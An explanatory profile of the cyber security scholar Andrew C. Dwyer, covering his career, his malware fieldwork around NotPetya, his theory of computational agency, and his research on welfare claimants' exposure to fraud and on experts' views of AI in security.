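# Andrew C. Dwyer: from malware research at Oxford to information security at Royal Holloway

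## Dwyer's career and current roles

Andrew C. Dwyer is a political geographer who studies cyber security. He has been a Lecturer in Information Security at Royal Holloway, University of London, since 2022. He also leads the UK Offensive Cyber Working Group, a mainly academic group on British offensive cyber policy that he co-founded in 2020. For his doctorate at Oxford, he studied malware, working partly inside an antivirus company's laboratory. He has since written about machine learning in security decisions, about whom security serves, and about the National Cyber Force, the British state body that conducts offensive cyber operations.

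Malware is software that someone writes to damage, spy on or take over computers. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh quote a fuller definition, published by the US standards institute NIST in 2013, which describes malware as a program that someone hides inside another program, intending to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise compromise the victim's system. This definition covers viruses, worms and Trojans, and it depends on the author's intent. Dwyer's thesis, *Malware ecologies* (2019), argues partly against tying malware so closely to the people who write it.

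Endpoint protection, the industry's newer name for antivirus, detects and blocks malware on endpoints, which are individual devices on a network, such as laptops or servers. Dwyer did his fieldwork at Sophos, a British company that sells endpoint protection software.

Critical security studies is a branch of social science that is not specific to computers. Its researchers ask who gets to define security, whom it protects and whom it harms, and they do not take the state's view of a threat as given. In his thesis, Dwyer complained that they had rarely looked at malware.

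States carry out offensive cyber operations, which the British government defines broadly as adding, deleting or manipulating data on a system or network to produce a physical, virtual or cognitive effect. A cognitive effect is one on what people perceive and believe. The definition, which *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) takes from the 2022 National Cyber Strategy, excludes spying that only copies data. The notes to *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (Devanny, Dwyer and colleagues, 2021) include an American case, in which US Cyber Command disrupted the internet access of a Russian "troll factory" on the day of the 2018 midterm elections.

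### Why a geographer works in information security

Information security departments mostly employ mathematicians and computer scientists. A geographer like Dwyer can work in one partly because geographers now study cyber security. In *Cyber Security*, a book chapter on geographers' work in this area, O'Grady and Dwyer trace the interest to the spread of computation through everyday life, critical infrastructure and state defence. They write that geographers treat cyber security as something that technologies, materials, cultures and bodies of knowledge produce together. Geographers therefore study encryption and malware infection as well as borders.

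Estonia's "data embassy", which keeps copies of government data on servers in another country, is an example of the kind of problem involved. In a 2019 article, Nicholas Robinson and two co-authors examined whether the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies, also protects such servers. Royal Holloway lists the article among the results of an arrangement in which staff from its Information Security Group (which Dwyer later joined) and its Department of Geography jointly supervise doctoral students on the politics of cyber security. Other topics have included maritime cyber regulation and how cryptocurrencies are treated in national security debates. The listed publications date from 2017 to 2019, so the Information Security Group had an established line of geopolitical research some years before it hired a geographer.

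Royal Holloway also had researchers whose methods were similar to Dwyer's. In its *Information Security Group Review 2024*, the head of department, Lizzie Coles-Kemp, divides the department's research into cryptography, systems, and "People and Society". In the same review, two ethnographers, Mikaela Brough and Rikke Bjerg Jensen, describe months of fieldwork with activist groups outside Europe, watching how people under threat from the state protect their information. Dwyer's Coursera profile, written for students taking Royal Holloway's online courses there, describes his interests as lying where the social sciences meet information security and mentions his experience of ethnographic and participatory research.

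Dwyer says his training also affects his conclusions. In his contribution to the collection that MacColl and colleagues edited, he doubts that British cyber operations require any "grand" theory, but adds that this reflects his own bias as a political geographer, since his discipline routinely questions structural explanations. He is contrasting his view with Cyber Persistence Theory, an influential American account which holds that the structure of cyberspace determines how every state can gain advantage there. Neil Ashdown, writing in the same volume, links that difference to the make-up of the two academic communities. American International Relations scholars shaped the US debate, while the smaller British field is a mix that includes history, war studies and security studies, and a geographer fits into it easily.

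### From Oxford to Durham

Dwyer has a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. Royal Holloway lists the subject as Cyber Security and the award date as 15 November 2019. The subject could mislead, because Dwyer entered as a cyber security student but wrote a geography thesis. Oxford's record of the thesis, *Malware ecologies*, lists both the Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security and the School of Geography and the Environment, and both listed supervisors came from the geography school. Centres for Doctoral Training are a British way of funding doctorates in yearly cohorts. Students usually take shared courses before moving to a department for their research.

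The money came through research grant EP/P00881X/1. The prefix "EP" marks grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main public funder of those subjects in Britain. The council thus appears to have paid for a thesis whose abstract calls for a "more-than-human" politics, a geographer's term for accounts in which non-human things take part in political life. Dwyer deposited the thesis on 3 October 2019, six weeks before the award.

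He held two other posts that year. He was a visiting fellow at "Dynamics of Security" (funding code SFB-TRR 138), a collaborative research centre in central Germany, and a postdoctoral Research Associate in the University of Bristol's Cyber Security Group, where he stayed into 2020. Royal Holloway gives only the years for both posts, so it is unclear how much either overlapped with the end of his doctorate. At some point before his present job, he was also a research affiliate of Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, which has since closed, and an assistant editor of the journal *Big Data & Society*.

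From 2020 to 2022 Dwyer was an Addison Wheeler Research Fellow at Durham University. The university's news item on *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* places him in the Department of Geography. Addison James Wheeler, a clergyman who took a first-class degree in divinity at Durham in 1907, left the university an endowment for early-career researchers when he died in 1967. He hoped it would increase people's knowledge of themselves so that they could make "better use of their life here on Earth". According to Durham University's *Addison Wheeler Fellows*, almost 40 researchers have held the fellowship. Each gets up to three years to pursue a project of their own design, without teaching or administrative duties.

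The endowment pays a salary and some research costs. Durham University's call for the 2026 round, *Addison Wheeler Fellowships*, offered six 36-month posts, open to any discipline, with starting salaries between £38,784 and £46,049. Fellows could claim up to £1,500 a year for travel and up to £5,000 for research activities, and each needed a mentor in a Durham department. The terms may have been different when Dwyer started in 2020.

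The scheme is valuable to someone a year out of a doctorate because it gives them time. Dwyer used some of it to write the National Cyber Force report, published in April 2021, with three co-authors. He left before the end of the three years the scheme allows. According to a contributor note on Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, he was still at Durham but due to start at Royal Holloway in the autumn of 2022.

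### The UK Offensive Cyber Working Group

The working group has lasted longer than any of his university posts. In their 2021 report, Devanny and colleagues describe it as a UK-based, academia-led initiative that examines the conceptual, policy and practical implications of offensive cyber activity in Britain. The report came from a joint project between the group and the Cyber Security Research Group at King's College London, with money from the Economic and Social Research Council.

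Dwyer writes in his author note in the 2026 collection that he co-founded the group in 2020. Royal Holloway's *ISG Academic provides expertise on ‘offensive cyber’ to UK Parliamentary committee* (2025) quotes him in March 2025 as having examined the subject "for over five years" as the group's lead. Taken literally, this means the group started by the end of March 2020, well before the government announced the National Cyber Force that November. But people round such figures, so this estimate is not reliable.

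He shared leadership of the group in its early years. The Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, introduced Amy Ertan as the group's co-chair at an event on the National Cyber Force. Ertan, another co-author of the 2021 report, was then a doctoral candidate in information security at Royal Holloway, so Dwyer was working with someone from his future department before he moved there. The Lawfare note from 2022 still lists him as "co-lead", but by 2024 his biographies listed him as "lead".

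On 3 March 2025, Dwyer gave evidence on offensive cyber to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, whose MPs and peers scrutinise government decisions on national security. This was the group's most visible moment in Parliament so far. Tim Stevens of King's College London, another co-author of the 2021 report, appeared with Dwyer.

### Roles since 2022

Dwyer has been a Lecturer at Royal Holloway since 2022, and his author note in the 2026 collection still lists that title. The rank is roughly that of an assistant professor in the United States.

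He teaches on two master's degrees, the MSc in Information Security and the MSc in Cyber Security, the latter offered with the University of London. Coles-Kemp announced in the departmental review that the MSc in Information Security would relaunch in September 2026 as an MSc in Information and Cyber Security, with more attention to AI. Dwyer also supervises doctoral students, and on his university profile he invites applications from people interested in the social, ethical and geopolitical sides of computation. The profile lists him as a current member of the editorial board of the journal *Digital Geography and Society*, with no starting date, and as leader of the working group. He still described himself as the group's lead in March 2025, but the 2026 author note mentions only that he co-founded it and has been active through it.

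Dwyer was an Associate Fellow of the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security (RISCS), a research body with funding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, until 2025. His own 2026 note gives that end date, and RISCS lists him as a former Associate Fellow on its alumni page. The online profile of him at RUSI, the London defence think tank that published the 2026 collection, still describes him as an Associate Fellow and is out of date. It is less clear when the fellowship began. Dwyer's 2026 note gives 2023, but the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's 2024 speaker biography gives the dates as "2024 – 2025". He may have been appointed in 2023 and renewed the next year, though neither text mentions a renewal.

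Alongside these posts, he has taken on outside projects, including a Microsoft-supported study for IE University in Spain on AI in electoral and parliamentary systems. He and colleagues also hold joint research grants on privacy and on AI-generated fakes.

The RISCS page lists three themes in Dwyer's research. "Contested (Geo)Political Economies of Cyber Policy" is about how regulation changes as security spreads into everyday life and as both companies and states take part in it, including through offensive operations. Under "'Critical' Approaches to Cyber Security", he asks what the usual idea of being secure leaves out, especially for marginalised people and those outside the richer countries. "Digital Decisions" is about how practitioners, researchers and policy-makers understand decisions made partly by machine learning. Dwyer presents this last theme as a continuation of his doctoral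 work on malware.

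## Malware as a political actor: the Sophos study and NotPetya

Dwyer spent seven months in the malware analysis laboratory at Sophos's British headquarters in Oxfordshire. He worked alongside the company's analysts, who examine suspect programs and write "detections", which endpoint protection products use to recognise malware. His method was autoethnography, in which a researcher takes part in a practice and uses that experience as evidence. In *Malware ecologies* he calls his version "becoming-analyst".

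Dwyer was in the laboratory on 27 June 2017, the day of the NotPetya attack. *Cybersecurity's grammars* (Dwyer, 2021; in print 2023) quotes his research diary for that afternoon. At about 2.15pm a breathless analyst, whom he calls Adam, ran in. People shouted across the rows of computers and pooled what they knew on a shared page, and Sophos quickly sent a detection to its customers.

The attackers hid NotPetya in an update to accounting software popular in Ukraine. It disabled computers across the country and then at international businesses, including FedEx and the drug company Merck. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. Most commentators asked who was responsible and what the attack meant for relations between states. Dwyer thinks those questions overlook the role of the computers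 themselves.

### From disease to ecology

People often describe malware in medical terms, such as virus, infection and quarantine. Dwyer calls the thinking behind this vocabulary "patho-logic". It blurs living and non-living matter, so that a computer seems to catch malware as a body catches a disease, and it also reduces malware to the intentions of whoever wrote it. These two ideas fit together oddly, since diseases have no authors, but both seem to treat the computer as a passive victim, healthy until something gets in from outside. On that view, an investigator only has to identify the malware and find out who sent it.

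Dwyer sets an "eco-logical" view against this. He argues that the computing environment helps to determine what malware does, so cyberspace is more than neutral ground that an attacker crosses on the way to a target. Within that environment malware makes "limited choices", and he counts it among the participants in producing security, as well as among the things that security people act on. (He later took the word "ecology" into joint research on technology more broadly.)

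The thesis has four cases. Conficker, which began spreading in 2008, was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Stuxnet sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The Dukes are a family of spying tools that security companies link to Russian intelligence. The last case pairs two outbreaks from 2017, NotPetya and WannaCry. Dwyer uses the cases partly to study the ad hoc political groups that form in response to malware.

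Stuxnet suits his argument well. As Noran Shafik Fouad recounts in *The Non-anthropocentric Informational Agents*, most observers believe that the American and Israeli governments designed it for one target and built in limits on its spread. It still infected more than 100,000 computers, including some at the American oil company Chevron. The Dukes look like a harder case for it, because spies who steer their tools towards chosen victims leave less to the environment, and their intentions explain more of what happens.

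### The three parts of a grammar

In the 2021 article, Dwyer borrows the term "grammar" from language. He uses it for what briefly results when written code, a computer's handling of that code and the surrounding conditions act together, rather than for a set of rules.

He calls the first part "propositions". These are the things people have written or built, including software and the arrangement of hardware, and they limit what can happen. The second is "computational cognition", in which a computer reads signs, interprets them and acts on the result. The third is "ecology", which covers whatever else affects the outcome, such as a company's network layout, investment decisions and electricity supply.

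NotPetya behaved differently depending on which antivirus product it found. If it found one product, it did not wipe the part of the disk that a computer needs to start. If it found either of two others, it did not use one of its methods of spreading. Dwyer asks whether the attackers wanted to spare users of the first product, and whether they feared that the other two would catch them. In his terms, NotPetya read the ecology it was in, interpreted it and acted.

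This example is weaker than it looks, because somebody wrote those conditions into the code. Dwyer read them at Sophos and describes them as "tightly defined". An investigator interested only in the attackers' intent would ask the same questions about them as he does. Dwyer says that the written conditions are "not, and cannot be, the whole story", but what the attackers did not plan is better evidence for this.

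Mærsk, the Danish shipping company, lost about US$300 million to NotPetya. Dwyer thinks it unlikely that the attackers explicitly intended to do severe damage to Mærsk or FedEx. The damage to each company depended partly on its earlier choices, such as how far it had separated its networks from one another.

To recover, Mærsk needed the data from its domain controllers, the servers that record who may use a system, but NotPetya had wiped all those connected to the company's network. The only known surviving copy was on a machine in Ghana that had gone offline in a power cut before the attack and stayed disconnected. Dwyer takes this story from *Sandworm* (2019) by the journalist Andy Greenberg, a book he also criticises for attributing all of NotPetya's agency to the people who wrote the malware.

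Dwyer thinks the power cut belongs in an account of NotPetya as much as the code does. This is convincing, because studying Russian intentions could not explain why Mærsk got its data back. He also says the episode shows how closely cyber security is tied to "coloniality", the lasting effects of colonial rule. He cites research on the politics of electricity in Ghana and Uganda but does not connect it to this blackout, so the claim remains a suggestion.

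The idea of ecology also has a practical use, because defenders can change their surroundings even when they cannot change their attackers. Dwyer mentions the 2020 compromise of SolarWinds, an IT supplier to many US government departments, and asks whether outsourced infrastructure is desirable at all. Much of the resulting advice, such as separating networks and keeping a backup offline, was standard in security engineering long before it was described in terms of grammar.

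But the Ghanaian machine and the antivirus checks do little to show that computation is itself a political actor, which is the claim that sets the article apart. The machine is evidence that ecology matters, since a power cut doesn't involve reading or interpreting anything. The antivirus checks are evidence that what the attackers wrote matters. Dwyer relies on theory to support the claim about computation itself.

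### Choice without decision

Most of the theory comes from N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar who writes about computing. Hayles divides the world into "cognizers", which read and interpret signs and make choices, and "noncognizers", which do not. She counts people, animals, plants and computers as cognizers, and rocks and ocean waves as noncognizers. Dwyer adopts this division and adds his own definition of the foundation of politics as a capacity to read, interpret and act on signs. Computers have that capacity, so on his definition they are political actors.

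Dwyer does not claim that they are like people. A single electronic circuit does little more than it is wired to do, and on its own it would be a noncognizer. Choice appears only when many layers of hardware and software work together, and even then it comes from calculation, not from social life or a body. He calls this kind of choice "alien", a word he takes from the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi.

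This is why he separates choice from decision. He uses "decision" to mean a high-level, reflective and human form of choice. He put the point most bluntly in *Algorithms Don't Make Decisions!*, a blog post of 8 May 2020, where he argued that "computation can never make a decision". In his view, algorithmic choices are still political because they affect the conditions in which people decide.

Soon after his doctorate, he made the same argument in a talk at King's College London on why people speak of "decision-making" in machine learning. He began with the common claims that AI will solve cyber security, threatens our existence, or will make better decisions than we do. He also argued that if computation helps to determine how an attack unfolds, current ideas of cyber weapons and cyber war rest on "shaky foundations", because "weapon" suggests a tool in somebody's hand.

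The distinction is useful because it accounts for the people who choose to act on an algorithm's output, whom a bank or a police force leaves out when it says that "the algorithm decided". But Dwyer does not always keep to his own terms. He and O'Grady introduced a review forum on Louise Amoore's book *Cloud Ethics* (2020), and in his commentary there he writes of algorithms that "extend logically to come to a decision". He is following Amoore's vocabulary, but the wording conflicts with his blog post.

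His definition of politics is a bigger problem. If reading, interpreting and acting on signs is enough to make something a political actor, then plants are political actors too, since Hayles counts them as cognizers. Some geographers would accept that, but we would then learn little about malware in particular by calling it political. A sceptic could also accept that NotPetya responded to what it found on a computer but deny that it interpreted anything. Dwyer relies on Hayles here and offers little argument of his own.

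He has kept the position since. *Ecological computationality* (2024), his chapter in Turnbull, Searle and Anderson-Elliott's *Digital ecologies*, again describes computation as a political actor that "reads, interprets, and acts", with scenes from the malware fieldwork. He also says the issue has become more pressing because the industry, which wants to detect malware faster and catch threats that nobody has seen before, relies more and more on computers to judge whether a program is malicious.

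### Machine learning and doubt

In conventional detection, an analyst specifies what to look for. With machine learning, a company typically trains a model on many malicious and harmless files. The model then scores new files, and the product blocks those that score above a threshold. Nobody has written the rule that separates the two groups, at least not in a form that a person could read in the code.

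Dwyer takes the other half of his theory from Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University who had also written *Thinking with Algorithms*, an introduction to Hayles's work on cognition and computation. In *Cloud Ethics* she argues that no one can read a machine learning algorithm's code and find the point at which it led to a particular output. Dwyer applies this to security and concludes that neither the code nor the training data of a detection system can fully explain what it flags, and that people can only "glimpse" the process.

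Machine learning therefore gives Dwyer a better case than NotPetya does, because no one writes out a trained model's criteria the way the attackers wrote NotPetya's conditions. Dwyer partly concedes this, saying that computers' cognitive abilities had so far been "relatively limited" and that malware was still closely tied to what hackers wrote. He expected machine learning to widen the range of computational choice, so his 2021 claim about computation as a political actor was partly a forecast.

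Dwyer's commentary on *Cloud Ethics* shows how Amoore changed his mind. She describes a surgical robot whose every movement draws on data from many earlier operations, and he recognised something similar from the malware laboratory, where a single automated action drew on many past ones. He used to ask her whether the thresholds that designers set were the key political issue. He came to agree that adjusting a threshold settles little, because such a system is meant to reduce many possible futures to one output that somebody will act on. His example from outside security is the algorithm that set British school exam results in 2020, whose grades the authorities eventually dropped for at least some pupils.

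Amoore writes at length about algorithms as a kind of writing that escapes its author. Dwyer presses her to pay more attention to what computation does beyond writing, and asks whether an algorithm is political only when a human activates it. Judging from the NotPetya article, he thinks an algorithm can be political without human activation.

Dwyer concludes that people who build automated security should not dismiss doubt as "the error, bug, or glitch". If a product blocks a harmless program, the company will normally treat this as a fault and correct it. But Dwyer argues that uncertainty is part of how such systems work, so correcting one fault does not remove the uncertainty.

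This is a sound warning against overconfidence. But engineers can judge a detection system without tracing an output to its source, by running the system on files whose status they already know and counting the false alarms and misses. These tests will not explain any single result and may not predict performance against new malware, but they allow a buyer or a regulator to hold a company to a standard. Dwyer goes further than the warning requires when he says that we can "never truly grasp" the politics of a cyber attack or of a detection based on machine learning. He bases this claim on the alien character of computation and does not examine any particular detection model.

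### Who answers for the damage

Dwyer denies that he is "writing-off" the responsibility of hackers by calling malware an actor. He argues that "we are responsible for propositions", meaning for what we write, but that we do not fully control the geopolitical consequences. He adds that researchers should therefore be even more alert to the dangers.

This answers only part of the objection. It keeps the attackers responsible for the code, but most people would blame them for the damage too, and here Dwyer becomes vague. He asks how closely we can hold "hackers, or the IT department at Mærsk" responsible for the full implications of NotPetya, as if the two were in a comparable position. The hackers released destructive software, while the IT department perhaps failed to separate its networks well enough. Dwyer also wants to replace talk of "collateral damage" with talk of political collaboration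 between people and computers. But a computer cannot answer for anything as a human collaborator can, so nobody is held responsible for its share of the blame.

Lack of control is also a poor excuse. A person who lights a fire in a dry forest does not control where it goes, and we usually think that makes the act worse. The people behind NotPetya released a program that spread by itself and, according to the Sophos analysts, lacked the code needed to restore a damaged computer. Dwyer himself says that the attackers had an "approximate idea" of where it would go. That is enough to call them reckless, even if they had never thought about Mærsk. Dwyer could accept this without giving up his account of ecology, but his reply is insufficient because he does not say it.

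His commentary on *Cloud Ethics* makes matters harder. He explains, with evident approval, why codes of ethics for engineers fall short, and writes that the "locus of responsibility" is a collective of people and machines rather than the rational individual. It is difficult to see how a court, or a government attributing an attack, could use that idea.

Fouad, a public policy researcher at Oxford who cites Dwyer, makes a more cautious case for the agency of software. She argues that code has an "agency of influence", without intention, consciousness or free will. In her view, this agency does not replace human agency and cannot be studied apart from what the code's writers wanted. Her evidence is mostly about how software is made and used. Large teams write programs that no single member fully understands. Malware authors cannot test their work on every system it will reach, and they can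 rarely call it back once they release it. WannaCry infected more than 230,000 systems in 150 countries, including some in the National Health Service, although nobody had aimed it at hospitals. The health service then took much of the blame because it had not installed a software update.

Fouad's version is easier to defend because it only requires software to run without supervision and have effects that its makers did not foresee, not to interpret anything. But she does not settle who is responsible either. She asks where the line falls between people and code, and quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck on modern risks: "Everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause."

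Others describe the same events and attribute agency only to people. Fouad quotes Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that WannaCry and NotPetya were deliberate attacks whose impact on Britain and its allies was accidental, and called them "basically accidents". That description covers everything that happened to Mærsk, including the luck in Ghana, without treating anything but humans as political actors. Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist, complains in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility* that our society "fumbles the assignment of responsibility for program output". She considers loose talk about what machines do part of the problem, and one of her examples is a headline in which Google's AI "has learned how to navigate like a human being".

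Neither of them is replying to Dwyer. The closest to a direct challenge comes from the Toronto geographer Emily Gilbert, who wrote about Amoore in the same forum. Gilbert accepts that algorithms go beyond what their designers intended, but she worries that dwelling on this seems to "shy away from holding to account the effects of algorithms". She also points out that armed forces invest in AI partly because of its complexity. Searle, Giraud and colleagues, who edited the book that contains Dwyer's chapter, raise a related concern in *What is Digital Ecologies?* They warn against treating a description of how people, technology and nature are entangled as an ethical or political achievement in itself.

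Dwyer is open to that charge in the NotPetya article, which ends by calling for more research into whom grammars affect and how they cause harm. Fouad uses less theory and goes further by recommending policy. She argues that if attackers cannot predict where their malware will go, governments should be wary of hacking other countries' systems and calling it defence. She also wants them to put more effort into getting companies to write secure software.

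## Joint research at Durham and Royal Holloway

Dwyer's NotPetya article left open the question of whom cyber security harms and how, and he has mostly worked on it with other people. At Durham he wrote a theoretical discussion with five other scholars, and at Royal Holloway he joined a study of people in northern England who depend on welfare payments. He has also interviewed experts for the British government about how new technologies may combine.

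### Whom cyber security is for

*What Can a Critical Cybersecurity Do?* (Dwyer, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) is a conversation between six academics, many of whom had never met. They wrote it during the pandemic, using video calls and shared documents. Each wrote an opening "provocation", to which another replied, and then all six wrote longer reflections. They kept some of their marginal comments as footnotes, which show where they disagreed.

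The authors complain that international relations scholars often treat the state as a sealed container, while computer scientists design for an abstract "user", often imagined as a rational, privileged and able-bodied man. They accept that such work has its uses, but object that neither group starts from people and communities. They add that researchers tend to follow the news from one big attack to the next and put much of their effort into helping governments improve national strategies.

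Lizzie Coles-Kemp, who later became Dwyer's head of department at Royal Holloway, works on the design of security technology. She challenges the assumption that protecting a technology and its data also protects the people who use it. She tests a security measure with four questions borrowed from Graham Smith: who or what needs securing, what does the securing, why, and against whom or what? The answers usually show that several parties benefit in different ways, often at others' expense. For instance, a strict identity check on a welfare website protects public money but may shut out a claimant who has no smartphone.

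The other authors have different concerns. Clare Stevens of the University of Portsmouth (not the Tim Stevens who gave evidence to Parliament with Dwyer) comes from critical security studies and international relations. She wants to "provincialize" cyber security, which means treating European ideas about it as the product of one region rather than a standard other places have yet to reach. Lilly Pijnenburg Muller, of King's College London and the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, studies technology and society together. She asks how people and machines produce the signs a system uses to recognise a threat, and what they leave out. This process is close to what Dwyer watched analysts do at Sophos.

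Pip Thornton of the University of Edinburgh used data from Google Ads to show that advertisers pay more for the word "cybersecurity" in some places than in others, and that Edinburgh is a British hotspot. She argues that security companies gain when people feel insecure. She and Dwyer also worked together on Zoom Obscura, a project in which artists explored ways for people to disguise or alter how they appear on video calls. Myriam Dunn Cavelty of ETH Zürich, who has long worked on cyber security in political science, would like her colleagues to drop the word "cyber". She also suggests working with armed forces and intelligence agencies to change the debate from inside.

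Dwyer proposes a "pluriversal" cyber security, taking the term from Arturo Escobar's work on design. It would recognise that there are many ways of living and avoid imposing one of them through security technology. He would begin by asking people outside the rich, mostly white countries how and why they are insecure, before anyone exports products or training to them. He admits that critical scholars, himself included, have struggled to say what the alternative would look like.

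He also disagrees with Dunn Cavelty about the label. He writes that if he stopped talking about cyber security, he would cut himself off from the powerful institutions he wants to challenge. He cites the Offensive Cyber Working Group as one of his attempts to enter their debates. He says this carries "great risks" but doesn't specify them. An obvious one is that critics may find it harder to oppose an institution once they become useful to it.

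The authors conclude that critical research may need to undo cyber security as much as do it. They want a home for many disciplines, alliances with neglected communities and with less natural partners, and researchers who constantly ask who benefits. These are aims for researchers, and the authors do not apply any of them to a real system. They assert that current cyber security is "ill-suited to the global majority" while acknowledging that all six of them belong to the minority. Dunn Cavelty concedes that having grand ideas is much easier than acting on them. Coles-Kemp's questions are the most usable part, because a designer could ask them about an actual product.

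### Snipers' alley

Coles-Kemp and Dwyer then studied people whom online services protect badly, working with Clara Crivellaro of Newcastle University's Open Lab and Claude Heath of Royal Holloway's Department of Media Arts. In *Friend or Foe?* (Dwyer, Coles-Kemp et al., 2025), published at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, they asked how people experience deception when they have little choice about going online.

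The idea came from three hours that one of the researchers spent in Yorkshire in late 2018 with five men who had been out of work for more than a year and volunteered at a social enterprise. The men valued the choice that computers gave them. Some had no way to cook at home, so being able to order takeaway food online mattered to them. But they had also come across fake job adverts and faulty goods, and had to judge each time whether an offer was real. The researchers compared this to a "snipers' alley", a narrow passage that people have to use even though they may come under fire there.

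In April 2023 the team took the idea to a community group in North East England that offers welfare and housing support. Twenty people attended three sessions of about two hours each. Charity and council workers came to the first session, 12 members of the community group, aged 18 to 72, came to the second, and some people from both returned for a final discussion. Participants wrote their answers on Post-it notes, which the researchers sorted into themes and discussed with them. Community workers helped choose the participants, because a lesson on how scams work could also teach someone to run one. After reviewers commented on the paper, two of the researchers went back in November 2024 to discuss the revised themes.

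One participant had sent money to a criminal who was using a friend's hacked Facebook account. The same person later received a letter from British Gas demanding payment. It looked fraudulent, so the participant rang a number from a different letter and learned that the letter was genuine but the demand was a mistake.

Dwyer and his co-authors write that governments, businesses, criminal fraudsters, and friends and family can all become "snipers". A government can become one through Universal Credit, a British welfare payment. Applicants need a smartphone with a camera, an internet connection and identity documents. Officials may later ask for information at short notice and cut the payment if it doesn't arrive. Community workers knew of families who claimed less than they were due because they feared a penalty for claiming too much.

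Businesses become snipers through contracts that are hard to leave and through "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Relatives often help with online forms, but they may unknowingly pass on a scam or abuse the person's trust. People with money, technical confidence and someone to ask can get through the same encounters unharmed.

The move online has also removed people who used to notice trouble, such as a postmaster who knew a customer's habits. Between 2022 and 2024 the government made extra payments to help poorer households with the cost of living, and fraudsters imitated the messages about them. Some participants, or people they knew, became reluctant to answer any such messages. The government's scheme and the fraudsters together caused this harm, which a study of fraud alone could easily miss.

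This is why Dwyer and colleagues want to move beyond standard threat models, which set out who might attack a system and how, so that designers can plan defences. They object that service providers draw up these models to protect themselves and assume that their users will be safe as a result. A welfare claimant then appears mainly as a possible fraudster, and the model has no obvious place for harm done by the welfare system.

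They add that machine learning can make this worse. A provider may use it to flag unusual behaviour, but what is unusual across a whole population may be normal for someone in difficult circumstances. That person may find it hard to learn what went wrong or to challenge it. Dwyer had the same worry in his malware work about the thresholds at which software blocks a program. But the authors take the point from earlier research. They did not examine a fraud-detection system, and they do not report that one had wrongly flagged any participant. One participant even described banks' monitoring of accounts as "a good type of snooping".

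The authors propose "opportunity models" as an addition to threat models. A designer would start from something a person wants to do, such as buying a gift, claiming a benefit or running a community forum on Facebook, and ask what support would make it possible. They connect this to a distinction in security studies between negative security, or freedom from a danger, and positive security, or freedom to do something. They suggest using simpler English and slowing some transactions down, because fraudsters exploit haste. Participants wanted "customer care" instead of customer service, with less emphasis on efficiency. In the long term, the authors want to change the market values behind digital services.

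The authors are right to keep threat models as well, since anyone who wants claimants to receive their money also needs to know how a thief might take it. But their proposal is still a sketch, because they did not build an opportunity model for a real service or compare one with a good threat model. Researchers on domestic abuse have adapted threat models to their own subject, so threat modelling may be more flexible than the criticism suggests. Slower transactions could also hurt someone who needs a payment that day.

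There is good evidence of how distrust of genuine organisations arises, but only weak evidence of how common it is. There were few participants, and they had volunteered because they were interested in fraud. The researchers say that their findings do not generalise, and that others could not easily repeat a study that relied on ten years of contact with the community. They also had the metaphor in mind before they arrived. When they returned in 2024, one participant stretched out both arms and described walking down the alley while "they" take everything. The description is vivid, but people may be inclined to accept an image offered by researchers they know and trust.

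The word "sniper" also blurs responsibility, much as Dwyer's account of NotPetya did. It covers a fraudster who means to do harm, an official who stops a payment under a rule that ministers could change, and a cousin who forwards a bad link, perhaps only by mistake. The paper separates legal from illegal conduct, but the shared label understates how different the remedies need to be. The participants were clearer about responsibility. They thought everyone should help to resist scams, but that the government, the police and fraud-prevention bodies were mainly responsible.

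### What experts expect from AI and converging technologies

Dwyer's next study was a policy report for a government department. He and his 2022 co-authors thought such work took up too much of the field's attention, but it fits his view that critics should take part in official debates. In *Securing converged technologies*, Dwyer and Brough (2025) asked how "technology convergence", the combining of previously separate technologies, might affect cyber security over the next 10 to 15 years. Mikaela Brough is the doctoral researcher at Royal Holloway who also does fieldwork with activists. Royal Holloway's project record, *Securing Converged Technologies*, lists a £9,904 grant from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for work between November 2024 and February 2025.

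Dwyer interviewed 16 experts online in January and February 2025, for about an hour each. Four more attended a three-hour workshop to check and extend the early analysis. Most of the 20 worked on cyber policy, computer science or defence, and all were academics or had been within the past five years. Dwyer and Brough found nearly all of them through their own contacts. They acknowledge that this narrowed the range of views and caution against treating the results as representative.

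The experts discussed AI more than any other technology. According to the report, they thought it more useful for defence than for attack, and one expected this to hold for the next five or ten years. Another said that companies buy software to detect intruders, get too many false alarms, and turn down its sensitivity until it is useless. AI could help by watching far more activity and doing much of what this expert called "the donkey-work".

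The report's counts give this conclusion only moderate support. Dwyer and Brough coded just two passages as saying that AI's benefits for defence outweigh its risks, compared with nine about AI as a threat to national security. Another 13 passages describe ways AI might help defenders, but that doesn't imply that defenders will have the advantage.

The experts disagreed about how much AI would help attackers. Five raised its potential to discover vulnerabilities, the flaws through which an attacker can enter a system. One called the implications "quite seismic" because less skilled attackers could find such flaws too, while others doubted that AI would make attackers much more capable. AI has since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws, so those doubts now look mistaken. Another expert worried more about AI's ability to hold conversations with victims. Criminals could already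 send a phishing email to a million people, but they needed a person to win each victim's trust over weeks of chat, and generative AI removes that limit.

Several concerns were more about how companies use AI than about what it can do. One expert was sure that Microsoft's Copilot assistant would have unforeseen problems, because companies had rushed to put AI into their products without enough testing. Another feared that automating junior work would leave fewer people with the basic skills to step in when an automated system fails.

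The experts found it much harder to name convergences. They talked about technologies singly or in pairs, most often AI with quantum technology, and according to the report nobody put three or more together. One did imagine a phone with a quantum random number generator and AI security software, linked to a smart ring, but expected the parts to stay isolated. Every technology they named was already on a list published by NATO or the European Union. They were more comfortable discussing past convergences, and six used the smartphone as an example, since it combined hardware, fast networks, social media and new ways of selling software, and would have been hard to plan for.

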